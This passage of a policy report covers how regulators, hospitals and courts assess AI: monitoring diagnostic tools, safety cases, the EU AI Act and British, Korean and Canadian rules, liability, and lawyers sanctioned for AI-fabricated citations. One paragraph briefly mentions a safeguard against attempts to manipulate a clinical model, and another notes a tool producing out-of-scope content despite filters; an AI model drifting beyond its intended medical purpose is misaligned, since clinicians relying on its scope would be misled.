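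These plans need thresholds for unacceptable performance, and statistics alone can't supply them. Suppose the correct diagnosis appears on the emergency tool's list for 90% of patients. If a hospital checks 500 cases a month, chance can move the monthly figure by about 2.6 percentage points either way, so a real fall to 88% might go unnoticed. A national service that checked 50,000 cases could detect a fall of half a point, which might not matter to patients. In both cases, the tool could stop recognising a rare but deadly condition without noticeably changing the average, so doctors would have to set separate limits for such conditions.

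### From approval to the emergency department

Approval doesn't show that a tool will work in a particular hospital. The nurses may use abbreviations the tool doesn't recognise, the patients may be older than those in the trial, and the tool may suggest scans that aren't available at night. The hospital can start by running the tool silently, which means it reads real notes but the doctors treating the patients don't see its lists of possible diagnoses. Other staff later compare those lists with the final diagnoses.

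TORTUS's developer compared how two safeguards performed in simulation and in real use. A safeguard against attempts to manipulate the model worked well in simulation but made no significant difference in real use, because users weren't trying to manipulate it. A filter for invented content worked in both. A hospital that had seen only the simulated results would have overestimated the first safeguard.

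Once doctors can see the lists, monitoring has to cover the doctors as well as the model. People tend to check a reliable tool less carefully over time, so the MHRA suggests that review times and the number of edits could show whether doctors are still paying attention. These signs are indirect, because a doctor may also review faster after learning which mistakes to look for.

Makers must also report serious incidents. British rules in force since 16 June 2025 strengthened this duty and set out how makers must collect data on devices in use, according to the British government's *Implementation of the future regulations*. In the EU, makers usually have at most 15 days to report, or 10 after a death. In Britain, patients and staff can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

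But an AI failure is harder to recognise than a broken pump. If the tool leaves an embolism off its list and the doctor sends the patient home, the patient's death may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. To detect such failures, the hospital would have to save every list and review it whenever a patient came back seriously ill or died.

#### A short safety case

England's health service requires makers of health software and the organisations that install it to write safety cases. A safety case consists of a claim about safety, an argument for it and evidence for each step of the argument. For example, a hospital's main claim might be that fewer patients will go home with an undetected pulmonary embolism, without an unacceptable increase in scans.

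| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reminds doctors of embolisms they would have missed | Its lists include most embolisms | A silent trial on local patients |
| An omission rarely misleads a doctor | Doctors record their own suspicions before seeing the list | Simulated cases with embolism wrongly left off |
| Extra suggestions don't cause too many scans | Doctors use a standard risk score before ordering one | Scan rates before and during a pilot |
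| The tool doesn't recommend treatment | Software removes such advice | Regular checks of a sample of lists |

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that 200 of 10,000 breathless patients a year have an embolism, and that doctors working alone suspect it in 160 of them. The silent trial suggests that the tool would list it for 190 of the 200 and omit it for 10.

Doctors alone would have missed 38 of the 190. If they act on half of the tool's reminders, 19 more patients get the right diagnosis. In the 10 cases where the tool omits the diagnosis, doctors alone would have suspected it in eight. If the omission leads them to drop a quarter of those suspicions, two patients no longer get the right diagnosis. The net gain is 17 patients.

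This result depends on how doctors respond to the lists. The silent trial can't measure that because doctors don't see the lists, so the hospital also needs the simulated cases and a supervised pilot. It also has to consider patients without an embolism. If the tool wrongly suggests an embolism for 1,500 of them, and a third of those 1,500 have a scan they would otherwise have avoided, that adds 500 scans. Doctors would have to decide whether 17 more correct diagnoses justify the radiation, cost and delay.

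The last row of the table needs particular care. Even with safeguards on, TORTUS produced out-of-scope content in a fifth of notes, so a filter is weak evidence that the emergency tool will stay within its purpose.

### Four sets of rules

In the EU, the emergency tool will have to comply with the AI Act as well as the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act treats a device as high-risk if it uses AI and needs outside assessment. Its maker must meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, some of which overlap with device rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a political agreement in May 2026 settled a long argument by keeping devices in this category. Machinery makers won an exemption from direct application of the Act, but device makers didn't, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act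 Omnibus provisional deal announced*.

The amendment that followed came into force in July 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including education, employment and the triage of emergency patients, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency might therefore have to comply eight months earlier than one that only suggests diagnoses.

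Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and is changing its device rules instead. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission, which published its advice a year later. The Commission's main proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. This would let a few well-prepared hospitals use the emergency tool under close supervision while its maker gathered evidence for full approval. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, a way for the public to look up safety problems, and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator.

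The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Staged authorisation would produce real-world evidence sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk and staff would be needed to supervise the tool. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, thinks the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills.

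South Korea has a separate law for digital medical products, the Digital Medical Products Act, which took effect in January 2025. Makers and importers of digital medical devices need approval or certification from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) (Choi, Kim and colleagues at the law firm Kim & Chang, 2025, in *Digital Healthcare 2025*). The same month, the ministry issued guidance on approving generative AI (summarised in MFDS, 2025). The maker of the emergency tool would find instructions there on managing the tool's risks and testing its performance. In July 2026, after companies had trouble with the approval process, the ministry clarified when digital devices need clinical trial data, according to Dailypharm.

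The Korean law also creates a category of health-support products, such as designated heart-rate apps, which the ministry doesn't regulate as medical devices. This gives makers of wellness products a clearer position than Numan had, but the ministry has to keep updating the category as products gain new functions. The ministry also designated 133 medical devices as innovative between 2020 and 2025, a third of them in the last year (MFDS (2026)).

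Canada regulates the tool under its ordinary device rules, which have four classes. Diagnostic devices are in class III if an error could put a patient in immediate danger, so the emergency tool would probably be in that class. Health Canada's 2025 guidance lets makers of machine-learning devices include a change plan in their licence application. Canada has dealt with planned updates without a new AI law, while Britain is still working on the legislation.

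### Who is liable when a doctor follows wrong advice

Suppose the tool omits an embolism, the doctor sends the patient home, and the patient dies. The family can't sue the AI because, as the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes, it has no legal personality in England and Wales. They would normally sue the hospital, because employers are responsible for their employees' negligence. A court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether there was a logical basis for doing so. Following the tool would not be a defence by itself. The doctor was probably negligent if the patient had obvious signs of a clot. If the signs were subtle, the family might argue instead that the hospital had introduced or supervised the tool badly.

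The hospital could try to recover some of the money from the maker under their contract, or the family could sue the maker directly. A new EU directive makes suing the maker easier for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so injured people have to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In the UK it is less clear whether product liability law covers software sold on its own.

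The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A public laboratory that gives away a medical model might therefore not be liable, while a company that sells an emergency tool built on it could be. If the doctor had used a general chatbot whose terms forbid medical use, the hospital would probably struggle to recover anything from its developer.

Members of the British Commission considered uncertainty over liability a significant obstacle to adopting AI, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. The Commission's final report recommends that contracts between makers and hospitals specify who controls which risks. This might stop a hospital from leaving all the risks to the doctor on duty. It would help patients less because they aren't parties to the contract. The Commission separately asks governments to make sure patients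 can get redress.

### Can good regulation be a national advantage?

Some people in mid-sized economies hope that a trusted regulator will attract companies. Newsroom America's *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) reported that the MHRA wants to deliver a global standard for regulating medical technology and AI by 2030. ai@cam, a Cambridge University AI programme, argues in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that much of the innovation people hope for depends on trustworthy institutions. Developers have shown some interest, with 51 applying to the second phase of the Airlock and seven getting places. But an evaluation of that phase found that participants mostly wanted clearer guidance, and applying to a free programme is a much smaller commitment than building a company in Britain.

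A small market makes even good regulation expensive per customer. Suppose it costs €500,000 to gather the evidence and get the emergency tool approved. Denmark has about 20 emergency hospitals, so the cost is about €25,000 each if they all buy it. With 1,000 hospitals across the EU, it falls to €500. A large American company can spread these costs over many products, but a start-up may have to pay them before its first sale. A regulator can reduce these costs without accepting weaker evidence by answering questions early and publishing worked examples.

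The advantage would be much larger if other countries accepted a regulator's decisions. Britain already accepts devices with the EU's CE mark and has consulted on doing so indefinitely. Its draft regulations would also create a route for devices approved by comparable regulators elsewhere. These arrangements help British hospitals get foreign products sooner, but they don't give British companies access to foreign markets. They may even give companies less reason to seek British approval first, because EU approval lets them sell in both places.

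Recognition can also end for political reasons. Swiss device makers lost easy access to the EU market in May 2021, when Switzerland and the EU failed to update their recognition agreement. The devices were as safe as before, but their makers now needed representatives inside the EU and new labels.

Sharing parts of the process is more realistic. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use the results of a common audit of how a company manages quality, and South Korea has expanded its use of these results (Roh, 2024). The audit saves a small company from repeating the same inspection in each country, but it doesn't establish that an AI tool gives good diagnoses.

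Regulating well is also hard without enough assessors. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, earlier than most comparable laws, but then had to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) gives missing standards and guidance as a key reason, and DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* adds that governments had been slow to designate organisations to assess products. In Britain, 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the existing rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

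A rich country can afford to hire assessors. Fifty specialists at £100,000 each would cost £5 million a year, roughly what it might cost to repeat Tenet's training once. They would be hard to recruit because the job requires people who understand both medicine and machine learning, and AI companies want to hire them too.

The most reliable benefit of competent regulation is probably domestic. It helps hospitals avoid bad tools and adopt good ones sooner, including those that run on American frontier models. A mid-sized economy can therefore benefit whether or not it builds its own medical model.

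## How courts and legal regulators decide whether to trust AI

In most countries, a company can sell software that assesses eviction notices without showing any regulator that it works. Legal regulators license people and firms rather than software. If a housing lawyer relies on the software, the lawyer is responsible for the result, as they would be for a trainee's work.

Lawyers must work competently, keep clients' affairs confidential and be honest with the court. A lawyer who breaches these duties can lose the right to practise, and law firms in England must carry insurance to protect their clients. In court, each side also has a reason to look for the other's mistakes, which is a safeguard that hospitals lack. This safeguard doesn't cover private advice to a client, such as a letter that wrongly advises a tenant to move out.

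### How a false citation leads to a sanction

The leading English ruling on false citations is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which arose from a man's claim that Haringey council in London should house him while it reviewed his homelessness case. In a written argument, his barrister cited five judgments that don't exist. One of them, El Gendi, had the reference number of a real dispute over a charity's business rates. Language models often make this kind of error, because a number in the right format is a likely continuation of a case name. The barrister also wrote that the council had a duty to house the man during the review, although the statute provides only that it "may" do so.

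On 4 February 2025, the council's solicitor wrote that they couldn't find the cases. The law centre representing the man asked the barrister for copies, but she never supplied them. In March the law centre sent the council a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain it. A judge then ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and required referrals to the regulators of barristers and solicitors.

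In June, two senior judges considered whether to go further and start contempt proceedings against the barrister. She denied using AI, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and may have had poor supervision, but warned other lawyers not to expect the same leniency.

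Anyone could have exposed the fake cases in minutes by searching the National Archives' free collection. The law centre hadn't checked because it normally trusted barristers to get their citations right. In a second case heard at the same time, a solicitor had trusted his client's AI-assisted research in a claim for £89.4 million. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application.

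### Why the warnings haven't been enough

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions from around the world in which a party relied on hallucinated material. It had 1,352 cases by late April 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, for the later figure. That is an increase of about five cases a day, though some of it may come from judges checking more carefully. The list can't show how often AI causes errors, because nobody knows how many accurate filings lawyers wrote with its help.

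Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction. Where they record a sum, the median is $3,000, which may not worry a large firm much.

Courts in mid-sized economies have responded to lawyers' misuse of AI with tougher penalties and new paperwork. *From hallucination to indictment* (Escott, 2025) describes how an Ontario judge referred a lawyer for criminal contempt for lying about having used ChatGPT. In July 2026, a Canadian tribunal suspended a lawyer for six months for citing three non-existent cases and then misleading the court about them (Law Society of Ireland, *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'*, 2026). Another Canadian lawyer had to pay a record C$31,150 in costs (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*).

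Regulators can also limit a lawyer's licence. After an Australian lawyer gave a court an inaccurate AI-generated list of cases, the state regulator barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' money, according to the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025). He may now work only as a supervised employee.

England's immigration tribunal has changed its forms so that a lawyer seeking judicial review must now sign a statement that each case cited exists, can be found using the citation, and supports the point made. The judges explained the change in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where they also said that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own.

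The third part of the statement matters because newer errors can be harder to spot. LIANS, which insures lawyers in Nova Scotia, describes a 2026 Ontario case in which a lawyer cited real judgments correctly but added quotations that weren't in them.

#### Do courts trust specialised tools more?

The Upper Tribunal warned about "non-specialist" AI but praised legal software as "of enormous benefit" when trained professionals use it. It had some basis for distrusting general tools. When the tribunal asked Google's AI about a fictitious case, Horleston, the AI named different judges each time the question was reworded.

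But specialised tools also make mistakes, as the tests of Lexis and Westlaw products showed. Vaquill estimates that 30 to 40 of the American lawyers' entries name a product sold to lawyers. In one, United States v. Farris, a lawyer used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeal court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The American court's position fits the evidence better, so a country that built its own legal model would still need lawyers to check every citation.

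### Authorising the service itself

England has also begun to license firms that provide legal services through AI. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Approval took eight months, according to the Law Society Gazette.

Under the SRA's conditions, Garfield's system can't propose case law and needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must have insurance. The ban on case law removes an obvious source of hallucinations, and it probably doesn't limit Garfield much, because many small debt claims depend on whether somebody delivered the goods and got paid. It would limit a service that advised homeless people more, because their rights may depend on how judges have interpreted a statute.

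The SRA licensed Garfield as a firm rather than licensing its model. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names Garfield's founder, Philip Young, as head of both legal practice and finance. The regulator's announcement doesn't give accuracy figures or explain what Garfield must do when it changes its base model, both of which a medical regulator would ask about.

Garfield's own figures, reported by the law firm Slaughter and May, show that clients have started more than 600 claims. In just over a year, Garfield recovered or resolved more than £500,000, or about £830 per claim started. It has also won its first court case, though Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* notes that people provided oversight and advocacy. Garfield's figures don't show how many claims failed, how many debtors would have paid after an ordinary letter, or whether anybody paid money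 they didn't owe because they couldn't afford a lawyer to contest the claim.

The SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, in February 2026 to advise on immigration. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, found no other country taking the same approach.

Authorisation doesn't cover the chatbots most people use. In England, anyone may give general legal advice, and companies need authorisation only for certain work, such as conducting litigation or advising on immigration. A tenant can therefore get advice on an eviction notice from a general chatbot whose developer has no legal licence and no insurance for negligent advice.

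Australia's rules are stricter on paper because only licensed lawyers may give legal advice. In Ba v Sterling Parts Australia (2026), a man without a lawyer claimed that his employer had dismissed him unlawfully, and relied on what he took to be an AI "legal expert". The Lawyer Mag's *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim* reports the court's view that AI isn't authorised to give legal advice anywhere in Australia. But the consequences fell on the man, who lost his case. According to the law firm Dundas Lawyers, the judge considered that his reliance on a fabricated list "bordered on contempt". The court also saw no evidence that he had followed its new instructions on checking AI material.

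Neither country prevents chatbots from answering legal questions. England at least gives companies a way to offer a supervised, insured alternative, and other mid-sized economies could easily copy its approach.

### The EU's category for judges' tools

The EU's AI Act will treat some legal AI as high-risk from December 2027. The category covers systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar systems for arbitrators and others who resolve disputes outside court.

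Whether a tool is in the category depends heavily on its intended user. The category includes a research tool made for judges, but not one made for the lawyers who argue in front of them or a tool that advises tenants. The Act also leaves out purely administrative help, such as anonymising judgments. A system can fall outside the category if it only does narrow preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished, provided it poses no significant risk.

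English courts aren't bound by the Act, but their use of AI shows how hard it would be to apply these distinctions. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), a speech by the Chancellor of the High Court, describes two secure systems for judges, a version of Microsoft's Copilot and one built by the courts service and justice ministry. Judges may use AI but remain fully responsible for their judgments. They use it to find old emails and to suggest details to remove from family cases, including combinations of facts that could identify someone. The courts are also considering using it to transcribe hearings.

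The Chancellor also uses Copilot to find inconsistencies in finished drafts, and has clarified some judgments as a result. Under the EU's rules, most of these uses would probably be administrative, and checking a finished draft might count as improving completed work. Asking the same software which precedents apply would be legal research. A regulator looking at the software alone couldn't tell which use a judge intended.

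### When client material enters a model

Using an AI tool can harm a client even if its answer is correct. Legal privilege, which lets clients withhold legal advice from opponents and courts, depends on confidentiality. In one of the cases before the Upper Tribunal, an immigration adviser had pasted client emails and government decision letters into ChatGPT. The judges considered that this placed the information in the public domain, breached confidentiality and waived privilege.

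That conclusion may not last. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that the High Court isn't bound by it and could distinguish between typing something into a chatbot and publishing it on the internet. The distinction seems sensible, since other people can't normally read a user's chats. For now, according to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026), the SRA treats the tribunal's view as good law, so a cautious solicitor has to follow it.

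The judges called ChatGPT an "open-source" tool. This could mislead law firms, because ChatGPT is a closed commercial service, while an open-weight model on a firm's own computers is among the safest choices for confidential files. The tribunal also accepted Microsoft Copilot for such work, so a firm can protect privilege by running its own model or by buying a commercial service on the right terms. Jacklin-Levin (2026), in *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege*, suggests that those terms should require confidentiality from the provider, forbid training on the material and control who has access to it.

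People who ask a chatbot for legal advice directly have less protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed prosecutors to see a defendant's exchanges with Claude. According to Jacklin-Levin, the judge reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and owes no professional duties, and that the defendant couldn't make the exchanges privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. Another American court reached the opposite conclusion on the same day in *Warner v Gilbarco*, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. South Africa has no definitive ruling on lawyers who put client information into public AI tools. Australian courts haven't yet tested privilege over AI-assisted work, according to Adhikari's *The AI question your firm's risk committee hasn't thought to ask* (2026).

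English legal advice privilege, which lets clients refuse to disclose what they discuss with their lawyers, may be hard to extend to chatbots. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it even to tax advice from accountants. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might therefore have to show the landlord the questions they asked a chatbot, while a richer tenant could keep the same conversation with a solicitor private. Clients of a licensed firm like Garfield would probably have a better claim to privilege, which is another reason to authorise such services.

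### What good assurance would measure

Sanctions deter carelessness, but they don't help a law centre choose which tool to buy. A justice ministry could test tools for the faults that matter most and publish the results.

| What to measure | How to test it | A fault the test would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Lawyers apply the Upper Tribunal's three-part statement to every citation | A real judgment with an invented quotation |
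| Current law | The same question with dates before and after a change | Advice based on the eviction rules before May 2026 |
| Jurisdiction | The same dispute in England, Wales and Scotland | English tenancy law applied to a tenant in Cardiff |
| Harm to people without lawyers | A trial with tenants, followed up for months | A tenant who leaves a home they could have kept |
| Review time | Records of how long advisers spend checking | A tool that takes longer to check than it saves |

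Review time can decide whether a tool is worth having. Suppose a tool saves a lawyer two hours of drafting but produces 20 citations that each take five minutes to check. Checking takes 100 minutes, so the lawyer saves only 20. If the tool linked each citation to the right paragraph and cut each check to two minutes, the lawyer would save 80 minutes. Better links might therefore help more than another round of training the model on legal material.

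Harm to people without lawyers is the hardest to measure. Charlotin's list includes people who went to court with false citations, but not those who followed bad advice and never went to court. A tenant who moves out because of a chatbot's mistaken advice that a notice was valid may never discover the mistake. To measure this harm, the ministry would have to recruit tenants when they received their notices, record the tool's advice and have housing lawyers review it later.

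### Access to justice and cheap wrong advice

Many people have no lawyer, so comparing a chatbot with a good solicitor can be misleading. In a Courts and Tribunals Judiciary speech, the Chancellor said that people who represent themselves with AI often present their cases more clearly than the judge would once have expected. Their documents can also be very long and contain errors. This is one judge's impression, supported by conversations with colleagues, and it concerns the quality of the documents more than who wins.

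To compare the possible gains and harms, suppose 1,000 tenants receive invalid eviction notices, and 300 of them would challenge the notices without advice. A chatbot gives the right answer 90% of the time, and every tenant follows its advice. Then 630 of the 700 who would have left now stay, but 30 of the 300 who would have stayed now leave. Overall, 600 more tenants keep their homes, at least for a while.

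But suppose another 4,000 tenants receive valid notices, and the chatbot wrongly tells 5% of them to contest the notice. Those 200 tenants would have hopeless cases and might have to pay the landlord's legal costs, and the courts would have less time for everyone else. Real tenants may also misunderstand the answer or leave out an important fact, as people did in the trial of medical chatbots, so the gain could be much smaller.

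The chatbot would also look much worse if the same tenants could otherwise have seen an adviser who was right 98% of the time. If a government used the chatbot to justify closing law centres, tenants could easily end up worse off. Courts may not make allowances for people who could get no other help. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026) includes an Alberta ruling that people without lawyers, like lawyers, "should not expect leniency" if they ignore clear rules on AI.

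A government could reduce these risks by giving the tool to advisers first. Haringey Law Centre had few staff, minimal public funding and a very large caseload, so it might benefit a great deal from software that sorted notices and drafted letters. It has since told its staff to check every citation from a barrister, and it would need enough staff to check every citation from an AI tool too.
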